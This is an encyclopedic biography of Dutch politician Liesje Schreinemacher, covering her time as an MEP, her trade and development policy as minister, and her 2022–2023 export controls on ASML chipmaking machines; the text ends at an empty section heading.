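# Liesje Schreinemacher: Dutch politician, Member of the European Parliament and trade minister

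## Education, early career and the European Parliament, 2002–2022

Liesje Schreinemacher, born in Rotterdam on 13 May 1983, is a Dutch politician and trained lawyer who belongs to the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD). She was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 2019 to 2022 and Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation from 2022 to 2024. In 2023, she introduced the Dutch export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Since January 2026 she has been Deputy Secretary-General of the Benelux Union, through which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg cooperate.

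Her posts run as follows, by the dates in the Benelux Union's *Liesje Schreinemacher*, an official CV, and in parliamentary and government records:

- 2009–2012: personal adviser to Johan Remkes and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, VVD members of the House of Representatives (the lower house of the Dutch parliament)
- 2012–2016: political adviser to Hennis-Plasschaert as Minister of Defence
- 2016–2019: lawyer in construction and public procurement law
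- 2 July 2019 – 9 January 2022: Member of the European Parliament
- 10 January 2022 – 2 July 2024: Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation, with maternity leave from December 2023 to April 2024
- 1–5 September 2023: acting Minister of Foreign Affairs, alongside her own post
- 2025: member of a Ministry of Finance advisory committee on objections in childcare benefit cases
- since January 2026: Deputy Secretary-General of the Benelux Union

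The VVD is a liberal-conservative party, which Mark Rutte led for most of his time as prime minister. It supports the European Union with reservations. In its programme for the 2019 European election, the VVD (2018) described the EU as a partnership between countries and promised to stay critical of it. Its MEPs sit in Renew Europe, the liberal group formed after that election when the older liberal group joined with Emmanuel Macron's En Marche. According to the VVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2019* (2020), Renew started with 108 seats and had 98 after the British members left. It was the third-largest group in Parliament, and the two largest, the centre-right EPP and the centre-left S&D, no longer had a majority between them.

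### Studies, staff work and legal practice

Schreinemacher took a bachelor's and a master's degree in communication science at the University of Amsterdam between 2002 and 2008. She then studied law while working as a political assistant and adviser. According to her CV, she did her law bachelor's at Amsterdam in 2009–2012 and her master's at Leiden University in 2014–2015.

In an interview with The Parliament Magazine, *5 questions with... Liesje Schreinemacher*, she said she studied in the evenings and at weekends alongside a job that was "anything but 9-to-5", and turned down many parties and dinners. She said this took four years, which matches three years for the bachelor's and one for the master's. The calendar span is closer to six years because there was a gap between the two degrees.

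Schreinemacher started work in The Hague in 2009 as an assistant to MPs. By her own count, she worked for Hennis-Plasschaert for about six years, first in the House and then, from 2012, at the Ministry of Defence. Neither role carried decision-making power, but she saw up close how ministers work, including in meetings with the prime minister and the commander of the armed forces. She said Hennis-Plasschaert had inspired her career more than anyone else, and recalled working with her from when hardly anyone knew Hennis-Plasschaert's name until she was one of the country's best-known politicians.

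In 2016 Schreinemacher left to practise law. She told the magazine that she wanted a career of her own, out of someone else's shadow. The firm she joined mostly represented the Dutch State in court. She had to start at the bottom, which she found somewhat humbling after the people she had worked with before. She specialised in construction and public procurement, the rules for putting public contracts out to tender. Her parliamentary work drew more visibly on this legal work than on anything else she had done before 2019.

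Schreinemacher seems to have held no office in the party organisation. According to the record, she worked on the staff of two VVD politicians and then stood as a candidate. The VVD's *Jaarverslag 2020* lists the national board, the regional chairs and the members of internal committees, but her name appears only in the pages on the European Parliament delegation. That report covers only one year, and a local or unpaid role before 2019 could easily have left no trace.

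### The 2019 election

The Netherlands had 26 European Parliament seats to fill on 23 May 2019. Dutch voters each pick one candidate on a party list, and that vote helps decide both how many seats the party gets and who fills them.

Seats are first allocated to parties. Dividing the 5,497,813 valid votes by 26 seats gives a quota of about 211,454 votes per seat. The VVD had 805,100 votes, enough for three full quotas. Its fourth seat was one of eight left over after every party had received its full seats. Each leftover seat goes in turn to the party that would have the highest average number of votes per seat if given it. The VVD's average with a fourth seat was 805,100 / 4 = 201,275, so it received the second of the eight.

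Schreinemacher stood fifth on the list, so on list order alone she would have missed out. What got her in was the rule on preference votes. As the Electoral Council explained in the Kiesraad's *Official results of the 2019 elections to the European Parliament* (2019), candidates whose personal vote exceeds 10 per cent of the quota take their party's seats first. In 2019 that threshold was 21,145 votes. List order decides only what is left over. The top five VVD candidates did as follows, according to the official record in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Model P 22-1 Proces-verbaal van de verkiezingsuitslag van het Europees Parlement* (2019):

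| List position | Candidate | Personal votes | Seat in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malik Azmani | 365,155 | yes |
| 2 | Jan Huitema | 115,738 | yes |
| 3 | Caroline Nagtegaal-van Doorn | 163,279 | yes |
| 4 | Bart Groothuis | 21,353 | no |
| 5 | Liesje Schreinemacher | 37,519 | yes |

Groothuis cleared the threshold too, by some 200 votes, so passing it did not settle the matter. Five candidates were over the line with four seats between them, and in that case the larger personal vote wins. Schreinemacher had 16,166 more votes than Groothuis. (He joined her soon enough: the VVD gained a fifth seat when the United Kingdom left the EU, and Groothuis took it from 1 February 2020.)

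Her vote was fairly concentrated around Amsterdam, where she was living at the time. She received 7,607 votes in the Amsterdam district, almost a quarter of the VVD's votes there and more than either Huitema or Nagtegaal. Together with the Haarlem and Den Helder districts, which cover the rest of the province of North Holland, Amsterdam supplied about 45 per cent of her total. She received 478 votes in the district of Rotterdam, her birthplace. Nationally she had under 5 per cent of the VVD's votes, a modest personal following, but the electoral system requires no more.

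### Committee and delegation seats

Individual MEPs can achieve most in committee, where members amend a text before the full Parliament votes on it. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates compromises on the group's behalf. A committee with a secondary interest in a file can send an opinion to the committee in charge. Substitute members take part in this work, but vote only in place of an absent full member.

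The European Parliament's *Liesje Schreinemacher*, the official page on her mandate, has these seats:

| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| International Trade | member | 2 July 2019 – 9 January 2022 |
| Legal Affairs | member | 2 July 2019 – 17 January 2021 |
| Legal Affairs | substitute | 18 January 2021 – 9 January 2022 |
| Internal Market and Consumer Protection | substitute | 2 July 2019 – 9 January 2022 |
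| Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age | substitute | 14 September 2020 – 9 January 2022 |
| Delegation for relations with the United States | member | 2 July 2019 – 9 January 2022 |
| Delegation for relations with Japan | substitute | 2 July 2019 – 9 January 2022 |
| Delegation to the EU–UK Parliamentary Partnership Assembly | member | 18 October 2021 – 9 January 2022 |

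The delegations maintain contact with foreign parliaments and have no legislative role. The same page lists her as a member of the VVD and Renew Europe throughout her term. The reference database EU Monitor wrongly lists her as an independent member in its entry *Mr.Drs. E.N.A.J. (Liesje) Schreinemacher*. It also gives the end of her term as 10 January 2022, the day the new Dutch cabinet took office, while the Parliament gives 9 January.

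From 1 November 2020 she was also a vice-chair of the LGBTI intergroup, an informal group of MEPs from different parties. She campaigned there against the "LGBT-free zones" in Poland, and according to the VVD she was one of the initiators of the declaration of the EU as an LGBTI freedom zone.

### Trade and reciprocity with China

She had the most scope to act on trade, because trade policy belongs to the EU and not to its member states. In an amendment to a parliamentary report on trade policy, she proposed a new recital recalling that the common commercial policy is an exclusive EU competence, which the Commission, the Council and the Parliament carry out together. In the next amendment, she asked the EU to step up its efforts for fair competition and a level playing field. Both are listed in *19 Amendments of Liesje SCHREINEMACHER related to 2019/2197(INI)* on Parltrack, a website that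 republishes the Parliament's data. Her short biography at the European Internet Forum also states that a level playing field "must always be the basis" of European market and trade policy, online as well as offline.

She mostly had China in mind. In 2020, by the VVD's account, she drew attention to unfair competition from Chinese companies, some of them state-subsidised, in investments, takeovers and public tenders. She wanted an open and fair trading relationship with mutual market access, but held that the EU must not be naive and that its relations with China at the time called for a critical attitude. She argued, for example, that Chinese manufacturers should not be free to sell buses in Europe while European firms had no real prospect of selling theirs in China.

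This is an argument for reciprocity, and it differs from ordinary protectionism because the threat to close one market is meant to open the other. It could cost European public buyers money, since the threat is empty unless they are willing to reject a cheaper bid now and then. Parltrack's *11 Shadow reports of Liesje SCHREINEMACHER* includes a report on a proposed regulation that would put the idea into law. The regulation covers the access of foreign goods and services to public procurement in the EU, and would set up procedures to support negotiations on access for European bidders abroad. It combined her old legal specialism with her main trade demand, although its title refers to third countries in general and does not mention China.

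The VVD reported that in 2020 Schreinemacher was also shadow rapporteur on new European export rules for technologies that can be used to violate human rights. The rules cover dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The party presented her work on them as part of the same critical stance towards China. Parltrack's list of her shadow reports does not include the file, so the claim relies on the party's account. If the party is right, she had helped negotiate export control law before she had to apply it to chipmaking machines as minister.

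She took a conciliatory line towards the United States. In 2019 she wrote to the US Congress urging it to keep talking and avoid a trade war, and repeated the message on a visit with the Parliament's delegation, according to the VVD. On the same trip she warned about 3D-printed weapons, whose blueprints she thought were too easy to obtain through the United States. Parltrack's *27 Plenary speeches of Liesje SCHREINEMACHER* includes early speeches on American tariffs after the ruling on Airbus subsidies and on the crisis at the World Trade Organization's appeals body. After Joe Biden's election she hoped for cooperation on open trade, security and climate, and for common technology standards based on Western values, but accepted that the relationship would not return to what it had been.

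She also followed the post-Brexit talks for Renew Europe as shadow rapporteur on the Parliament's recommendations for the new partnership with the United Kingdom. She joined the joint assembly with British parliamentarians less than three months before she left the Parliament.

Her written explanations of vote make some of her positions easier to establish. The European Parliament has three, all from the last months of 2021. She filed them in the name of the VVD, so they are stronger evidence of the party's position than of her own. The party abstained on the "Farm to Fork" food strategy. It broadly supported the aims but objected to binding targets set without assessing their feasibility, and to a passage that would have ruled out in advance ratifying the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. It also abstained on a report about harmful tax practices because it wanted tax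 to remain a national power. It voted for a report on organised crime in the Western Balkans, but did not think Kosovo had made enough progress on the rule of law to qualify for visa-free travel.

### Procurement, small firms and consumers

Schreinemacher is listed as rapporteur for one opinion, the Internal Market Committee's opinion of 30 September 2020 on a new strategy for small and medium-sized enterprises. She was responsible for drafting it and brokering compromises, though an opinion only advises the committee in charge.

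Schreinemacher's individual influence is clearest in defence procurement, where she could draw on four years at the Ministry of Defence and three as a procurement lawyer. She was shadow rapporteur for the Parliament's review of how well the EU's directive on defence contracts worked in practice, and tabled 17 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Liesje SCHREINEMACHER related to 2019/2204(INI)*. The draft report described the directive as an effort to make it easier for defence companies to enter other member states' markets. One of her amendments changed this to ensuring that they could. The difference matters because governments tend to buy weapons from domestic companies. The VVD says she also successfully pressed for access for smaller firms.

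On the Legal Affairs Committee, she worked on a directive that lets organisations bring collective claims on behalf of consumers harmed by a company. The VVD's annual report credits her with concluding the agreement on it. This somewhat overstates her part, since Parltrack lists her as a shadow rapporteur, who negotiates for one political group while the rapporteur leads. Parltrack also lists her as shadow rapporteur on two regulations about the exchange of evidence and documents between courts in different member states. She also pressed the European Commission to act on a common charger for mobile devices, because she thought years of delay had harmed consumers and the environment.

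### Artificial intelligence and digital rules

Schreinemacher's most substantial file on AI dealt with who pays when an AI system causes damage. The VVD lists AI and future liability law among her subjects on the Legal Affairs Committee in 2019. Axel Voss of the EPP was rapporteur for the committee's report on the question, and Parltrack lists Schreinemacher as shadow rapporteur for Renew Europe, one of six in the lead committee. Parliament adopted the text on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

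The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) invokes Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament ask the Commission to propose a law but not propose one itself. The Parliament asked for a regulation on the claims that people and companies could bring against the operators of AI systems. It also wanted the Product Liability Directive revised, under which people claim compensation for defective products. According to the Parliament's summary, the directive had proven effective for more than 30 years but needed adapting to the digital world.

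It is hard to tell how much of this was Schreinemacher's doing, because she negotiated for her group alongside five other shadow rapporteurs on a text that almost everyone ended up supporting. Her second, smaller AI file was a Legal Affairs opinion of 25 February 2021 on removing barriers in the digital single market and improving the use of AI for consumers. Marion Walsmann drafted the opinion, and Schreinemacher was shadow rapporteur.

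According to the VVD's report for 2020, Schreinemacher called attention to the rapid changes that digitalisation and AI were bringing, with opportunities as well as challenges. She thought the large technology companies threatened to dominate their markets and abuse that position. She wanted European rules to restore a level playing field for businesses and give users back some control over their online environment. Her argument was about competition and consumer protection, and AI was one of the developments that made it pressing. She was also a substitute member of the special committee on AI, but that does not show that she held any further views on the subject.

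Schreinemacher also worked on the regulation of big platforms during her last period in Brussels. As a shadow rapporteur, she met the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, about product safety and the EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. She also met the Dutch product safety authority. The Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on product safety, for which the Parliament still lists her as shadow rapporteur, came out on 18 March 2022, more than two months after she became a minister in The Hague.

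## Trade and development policy as minister

Schreinemacher joined the fourth Rutte cabinet as a minister without portfolio, which in the Netherlands means a full cabinet member who heads no ministry. She worked within the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and was responsible for foreign trade, development aid and export controls on military and dual-use goods. Unlike state secretaries, who are junior ministers, she had a vote in the Council of Ministers.

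### What she could decide

Schreinemacher could commit money herself within an approved budget. For example, Dutch government news items report that she released €10 million for emergency aid in Syria and €20 million for victims of the war in Ukraine, small sums compared with a humanitarian budget of more than €500 million a year. She also decided on export licences, which was her most important power in 2023, when she restricted sales of chipmaking equipment.

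Schreinemacher could not make larger decisions alone. The cabinet had to approve her main policy paper and the Dutch position on any proposed EU law, and both houses of parliament had to pass her budget as a bill. The Government Accounts Act also required her to justify major new spending to the House of Representatives, which she did in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), a letter with annexes for the new policy.

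Schreinemacher had limited influence over trade policy because the EU sets it, and a Dutch minister can do little more than argue for a position among the other governments. Within the Dutch government, she shared responsibility for export promotion with the economy minister. In June 2022, the two set out a joint agenda in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), in which they described themselves as jointly responsible for promoting trade, innovation and investment.

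### The 2022 policy paper

On 24 June 2022 Schreinemacher sent the House her main policy paper, *Doen waar Nederland goed in is* ("Doing what the Netherlands is good at"). It followed seven round tables and an online consultation in which 200 participants sent in more than 700 pages of suggestions.

Its central argument is that trade and aid reinforce each other. Aid helps poor countries grow, and as they grow they become trading partners. Dutch companies that enter early win a good position in the new market, and their investment speeds up growth. The cabinet also expected lower poverty to reduce radicalisation and irregular migration. It openly acknowledged the Dutch interest, noting that exports supported 2.5 million full-time jobs, over 30 per cent of Dutch employment.

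The idea was not new. Hedwig Bruggeman of Wageningen University, Bruggeman (2022), in *Perspectief op beleidsnota 'Doen waar Nederland goed in is'*, wrote that the paper continued and strengthened an existing line. The Foreign Ministry's evaluation department had already reviewed that line. Its verdict was positive on the whole, but it found that the ministry had done little to make aid and trade work together. Schreinemacher's remedy was to concentrate on fewer countries, in three lists:

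| List | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Priority trade markets | 25 | Mostly large or nearby economies, including Germany, Belgium, the United States, China, India and Japan |
| Development aid | 22 | 12 with broad programmes, such as Mali, Ethiopia and Yemen; 10 with specific goals, such as Jordan and Kenya |
| Combined trade and aid | 14 | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Ivory Coast, Kenya, South Africa, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Colombia, Ukraine |

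The trade list gave existing trade with the Netherlands a weight of 60 per cent, market size 30 per cent and the added value of economic diplomacy 10 per cent. This weighting favoured countries where Dutch companies were already doing well. The cabinet then considered geopolitics, security, innovation and sustainability.

None of the 12 countries with broad aid programmes, most of them among the world's poorest, is on the list of "combination countries". Those are mainly middle-income economies, where companies are more likely to find customers. The paper's main argument therefore applied least to the poorest countries, where the Netherlands continued to provide more conventional aid.

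That aid was to focus on areas of Dutch expertise, such as water, agriculture, and sexual and reproductive health. The cabinet would leave basic education to other donors, wind down bilateral aid to Mauritania, Algeria and Libya, and cut the number of countries eligible for private-sector support from 70 to about 40. Its targets for 2030 included access to renewable energy for 100 million people, twice the earlier goal, and an end to malnutrition for at least 32 million.

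### Trade files

The trade file with the clearest personal link to her was the International Procurement Instrument, an EU regulation on foreign access to public contracts that she had followed as a shadow rapporteur in Brussels. By June 2022 it was about to take effect. If a country shuts out European bidders, the EU can temporarily exclude that country's companies from European tenders or mark down their bids. She had argued for this reciprocity as an MEP, and her policy paper presented it as part of making the economy more resilient. The paper summed up the wider approach, towards China in particular, as "open where possible, protect where necessary".

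Schreinemacher also had to carry out a promise that the previous cabinet had made at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, to stop direct public support for fossil energy projects abroad. Her paper extended this to trade promotion and allowed exceptions on three grounds:

- the project would do much to relieve an energy shortage in a low-income country with extreme energy poverty
- it would contribute significantly to a path towards climate neutrality
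- no feasible sustainable alternative existed, and the country was investing in renewables

Any one of these could be enough, and the second in particular leaves a lot to judgement.

On 31 May 2022, she promised the House a raw materials strategy by the end of the year to reduce unwanted dependence on countries such as China and Russia. The paper also named AI, quantum computing, photonics and semiconductors as sensitive technologies whose spread the cabinet wanted to control where necessary.

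### The aid budget

The coalition had promised an extra €300 million a year for aid in 2022–2024 and €500 million a year from 2025. The extra money was to bring aid to 0.65 per cent of gross national income (GNI) at the end of the cabinet's term, compared with a forecast of 0.56 per cent without it. The international norm is 0.7 per cent.

Schreinemacher's plans went well beyond the coalition money. These are the increases in her policy paper, in millions of euros:

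| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined trade, investment and aid | – | 84 | 115 | 125 | 180 | 190 |
| Food security | – | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climate | 30 | 65 | 100 | 230 | 265 | 290 |
| Global health | 60 | 106 | 110 | 115 | 125 | 130 |
| Humanitarian aid | 82 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Refugee reception near conflict areas | 60 | 145 | 145 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
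| Multilateral organisations | – | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 232 | 670 | 765 | 985 | 1,085 | 1,125 |

Most of this money came from economic growth. The Dutch aid budget rises and falls with GNI, and the recovery from the pandemic had freed about €500 million to redistribute in 2023, rising to some €825 million later. Together with the coalition's €300 million, that makes about €800 million for 2023, but the planned increases totalled €670 million. For the final years, the two sources add up to about €1,325 million, compared with planned increases of €1,125 million.

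Asylum costs probably explain much of that gap. The Netherlands pays part of the cost of receiving asylum seekers at home from its aid budget, and the cabinet set money aside for a rise in those costs before it divided up the rest. If the aid budget stays the same, higher reception costs leave less for other aid. Both kinds of spending count as aid, so the country could reach 0.65 per cent of GNI while less of the money went abroad.

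A budget reserve absorbed changes in GNI and asylum costs so that the ministry would not have to stop programmes mid-year. The reserve was limited, however, and the cabinet expected to revise the planned figures above with each new economic forecast.

The permanent €500 million increase her coalition had promised was due to begin in 2025. Schreinemacher left office in July 2024, so her own budgets carried the smaller, temporary increase. Her successors planned cuts instead. In a 2025 debate, according to the record published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the DENK MP Stephan van Baarle put the planned cut at €2.4 billion a year from 2027, nearly five times the promised increase.

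### Support for Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after Schreinemacher took office. She was responsible for humanitarian aid and reconstruction, while the Ministry of Defence handled weapons. The first Dutch package of 2023, worth €274 million, covered both defence and recovery. The government's announcement presents her as the responsible minister, but the money did not necessarily all come from her budget. In June 2023, the Netherlands also sent aid supplies to a flooded region of Ukraine.

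A year earlier, her policy paper had prepared for Ukraine's reconstruction by putting the country on the list of combination countries, as the only European one, and keeping it eligible for private-sector support for as long as necessary. Decisions about rebuilding were primarily for the Ukrainians, but the cabinet would look for ways to position Dutch companies to contribute.

### Due diligence rules and the business lobby

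Due diligence rules require companies to check their supply chains for abuses such as child labour and environmental damage, and to act on what they find. Schreinemacher had worked on the subject as an MEP and dealt with it again as minister.

The Dutch Labour MEP Lara Wolters had drafted a report on the law that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to propose. On 16 February 2022 the investigative news site Follow the Money published an article alleging that Schreinemacher had helped the business lobby to resist such rules. Jasper van Dijk, an MP for the Socialist Party, sent her written questions the same day. Their exchange, Van Dijk and Schreinemacher's *Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (SP)* (2022), quotes the article's main claims that VNO-NCW, the largest Dutch employers' federation, had found an ally in her for weakening the law, and that she had tabled 89 amendments to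 Wolters's report in which the lobby's arguments recurred.

Van Dijk also asked whether she had wanted to limit the rules to large companies and their direct suppliers. If a clothing brand buys from a sewing factory, a law with that limit would not cover child labour on a cotton farm several steps further back in the supply chain.

Schreinemacher replied on 9 March with a slightly higher count, saying she had tabled or co-signed 92 of the 818 amendments, partly on behalf of the VVD delegation. She wrote that they dealt with legal certainty and whether companies could carry out the rules, and that she had used them as a starting point for negotiations rather than putting them to a vote. She confirmed that the VVD had abstained on the report. She also wrote that it was not for her to judge whether VNO-NCW had an ally in her.

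Schreinemacher answered four questions together without specifically addressing large companies or direct suppliers, so she neither confirmed nor denied the most concrete charge. Her point about the vote is also fairly weak, since initial proposals influence a compromise even if nobody votes on them. Van Dijk's evidence is her amendments, which can show that she and the employers wanted similar things. Showing that they worked together would take more, such as emails or records of meetings, and he cites none in his questions.

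Van Dijk suggested giving the file to another minister. Schreinemacher answered that she had always thought clear, effective legislation helped prevent abuses, and that she would carry out the coalition agreement. The agreement committed the cabinet to promoting due diligence law in the EU and introducing a Dutch law that took account of a level playing field with neighbouring countries. She had made the same commitment in a planning letter to the House, which she signed as minister (Schreinemacher, 2022).

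She also rejected the claim that business had lobbied against such laws for years. Employers had backed legislation through the Social and Economic Council, an advisory body they share with trade unions and independent experts, and more than 100 companies and trade associations had just called for an effective EU law. However, *Obstruct, delay, weaken*, by SOMO, a research organisation critical of corporate power, describes VNO-NCW as a long-standing and fierce opponent that turned to weakening the rules once they seemed inevitable.

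Marieke Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked whether VNO-NCW took one position in The Hague and another in Brussels. In Koekkoek and Schreinemacher's *Vragen van het lid Koekkoek (Volt)* (2022), the minister replied that she had no concrete indications of this and that the federation had contributed constructively to consultations. Koekkoek also wanted her to commit to the OECD guidelines, under which companies are responsible for checking their whole supply chain. Schreinemacher said the Netherlands endorsed them and would encourage companies to follow them. She listed effectiveness, proportionality and a level playing field as the considerations for the EU law.

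By then the Commission had published its proposal, on 23 February 2022. Schreinemacher planned to base the Dutch bill on it and keep the two aligned, and she expected to send the bill to the House by the summer of 2023. Meanwhile, companies that wanted government help with exports had to meet standards for responsible business. The check was stricter for subsidies than for joining a trade mission.

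Six MPs did not want to wait and sponsored their own bill, which had reached the committee stage by January 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2023). The sponsors included Van Dijk and Koekkoek, who had both questioned Schreinemacher, as well as MPs from D66 and the Christian Union, which governed with the VVD. The disagreement was mostly about whether Dutch law should come before EU rules. Schreinemacher feared that Dutch companies would face rules their neighbours did not, while Koekkoek argued that an ambitious Dutch proposal would put pressure on Brussels to go further.

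### Criticism of combining trade and aid

The development sector was uneasy about Schreinemacher early on. The development magazine *Vice Versa* asked in the headline of its review of her first 100 days whether she had a blind spot. In February 2023, the investigative programme *Argos* asked whether development cooperation was coming to an end.

The policy paper drew more specific objections. *Doing what the Netherlands does best*, a commentary from the Foundation Max van der Stoel, which has ties to the Labour Party, welcomed the larger budget but accused Schreinemacher of assuming that growth would automatically reach the poorest. It quoted Marit Maij, director of ActionAid Netherlands, who said trade was important but did not bring development by itself. The trade union organisation CNV Internationaal (2022) was milder. It saw promise in combining aid and trade, provided the minister looked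 at the quality of jobs as well as inclusive growth.

The paper promised support for small businesses in developing countries, vocational training for young Africans and help for local exporters in meeting EU standards. These measures could spread the gains from trade more widely, but the paper gives much more detail on how Dutch companies would enter new markets than on how poor people would benefit as a result.

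The foundation's second objection was that tied aid was coming back. Aid is tied when the recipient has to spend it on goods or services from the donor country, which usually makes projects more expensive. Schreinemacher wanted Dutch companies to carry out 70 per cent of the contracts under two infrastructure programmes, DRIVE and D2B, citing the companies' capacity to innovate. A target is looser than a contractual obligation, but by the paper's own account this one meant a significant increase for DRIVE. Officials would probably have to favour Dutch bids to reach it, and the paper does not address the extra cost.

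Oxfam Novib went further and said the Netherlands would soon be the largest recipient of its own aid budget. The figures do not support this. The 70 per cent target covered two programmes, and combined trade and aid accounted for about an eighth of the planned increases in 2023, rising to a sixth by 2027. Asylum reception would have been a better example, since that money does stay in the Netherlands.

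The foundation also complained about policies outside the aid budget, pointing out that the Netherlands ranked 160th of 163 countries on an index of how a country's actions affect other countries' chances of meeting the UN development goals. It accused Schreinemacher of reducing the problem to a matter of better cooperation between ministries. That was somewhat unfair, because the paper also promised a revised action plan on the Dutch climate, land and water footprint, illicit money flows through the Netherlands and global health, though it left the measures themselves for later.

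Critics also objected to the title. They argued that a policy of doing what the Netherlands is good at starts from what the country has to offer, when aid should start from what people need. In her paper, Schreinemacher promised more influence for organisations in developing countries, and she had set up a youth advisory committee. The House committee debated the paper with her on 28 September 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2022).

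### What her successors kept and reversed

Reinette Klever of the radical-right Party for Freedom (PVV) took over in July 2024, and "aid" replaced "cooperation" in the job title. She set out a new aid policy in February 2025, which senators discussed with experts the following month (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2025). After she left in June 2025, the trade portfolio went to a state secretary.

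Sjoerd Sjoerdsma of D66 has held the full post since February 2026, with "development cooperation" back in the title, according to a Tweede Kamer committee record from that year. Some of the aid money also seems to be returning. Wynia's Week's *Sjoerd Sjoerdsma is op weg naar de uitgang*, an opinion piece hostile to aid spending, reports a €380 million deal with GroenLinks-PvdA to get the budget through the Senate. The outlet's later *Hoe D66 en PRO de ontwikkelingshulp-bezuinigingen van het kabinet-Schoof terugdraaien* describes the cuts as being reversed. Even if all €380 million went to aid every year, it would make up only about a sixth of the €2.4 billion.

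The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 but then began loosening it. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer, a later Dutch cabinet supported streamlining companies' reporting duties and pointed to the Commission's first "Omnibus" package, which simplifies the directive.

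## Export controls on chipmaking equipment, 2022–2023

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines to print the pattern of each layer with light. The most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models, need the finest patterns and therefore the best machines. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It also had 95 per cent of the market for the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* (van der Lugt and van der Putten, 2022), an analysis in the magazine of the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael. Nikon of Japan had the rest.

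On 7 October 2022 the United States adopted rules meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking. American companies could in principle no longer export very advanced chips or American chipmaking technology to China, and US citizens and residents had to stop supporting advanced chip production there. The rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. ASML estimated that the rules could affect about 5 per cent of its sales.

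Washington also wanted to stop ASML's sales of DUV machines to China, which accounted for 34 per cent of the company's sales in the first quarter of 2022, but could not easily do so by itself. Van der Lugt and van der Putten explained that the US could require a licence for a foreign machine only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and ASML used relatively few. The US therefore needed the help of the Dutch government, where Schreinemacher was the minister responsible for export licences.

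### Her position in November 2022

Schreinemacher set out her position in an interview with the newspaper NRC on 18 November. The Japan Times quoted her as saying that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment in consultation with countries such as Japan and the US. She preferred to act together with the EU, but thought the Netherlands might have to take a first step.

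Marieke Koekkoek of Volt questioned her about this four days later in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. Koekkoek thought the US was pursuing economic goals under the guise of security. She doubted that the Netherlands could hold its own in its talks with the US and Japan, and wanted it to negotiate as part of the EU, alongside Germany and France.

Schreinemacher replied that the export of dual-use goods was a national power, which other member states might not want to hand to the European Commission either. She was also wary of a joint negotiation, saying the Netherlands would be worse off if the EU negotiated everything as one package and ended up giving DUV technology away to the US. German companies were part of ASML's network, but Germany did not have the technology itself. She saw any new restriction as a Dutch decision about Dutch security, rather than a step towards the US.

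Van der Lugt and van der Putten agreed with Koekkoek. They argued that the American rules focused on lithography and deposition (laying thin films of material on the wafer), where European companies were strong, and left out etching, where American companies were ahead. European companies would therefore lose much more than American ones if the Netherlands and Japan copied the rules. This is a good argument for bargaining hard, but a weaker one for having Brussels do the bargaining. A common EU position would have needed support from governments that had little at stake and still set their own export controls.

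Alexander Hammelburg of D66 objected to having to read about Schreinemacher's dilemma in vague terms in NRC, and asked for a letter before the House's technical briefing. She answered that she could say little in public about talks with allies, and that the briefing was meant for that. The next day, the House committee asked for a letter. She sent one on 1 December, the date of the first of two confidential briefings, which left Hammelburg very little time to use it. Only MPs could read its annex.

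### Did the EUV controls come from a US deal?

Koekkoek also mentioned that ASML could not sell EUV machines to China. Schreinemacher said that EUV technology was already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees by consensus which arms and dual-use goods to control. She said that many countries had made those agreements and that they did not stem from a bilateral deal with the US.

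This is correct about the list but omits the licensing decision, which mattered more. Listing a machine means that the exporter needs a licence, which the Dutch government can grant or refuse. According to van der Lugt and van der Putten, American officials lobbied in 2018 and 2019 to have ASML's EUV licences for China revoked, and Rutte agreed to block the exports after seeing a classified US intelligence report in July 2019. A Reuters article in the South China Morning Post, *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*, likewise dates the Dutch refusals to 2019, after a pressure campaign by the Trump administration. The Dutch government kept EUV machines from China after the US pushed it to do so, though there may never have been a formal deal.

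### The licensing framework

The letter of 1 December, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), explained how the government judged applications. For any dual-use product, officials look at what it is, what it can do, who will use it and where it is going. The cabinet thought this was not enough for chip technology, because chips go into fridges and weapons alike and Dutch companies have an unusual position in the supply chain. It had therefore added a framework with three aims:

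- preventing Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- preventing undesirable strategic dependencies
- preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards

The cabinet had adopted this framework on 18 December 2020, more than a year before Schreinemacher took office, and had informed the House confidentially the same day. In 2023 she extended its criteria to more goods. Her letter did not rank the aims. Officials would weigh them case by case, and she wrote that how they did so could change over time.

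### From Buitenhof to the March letter

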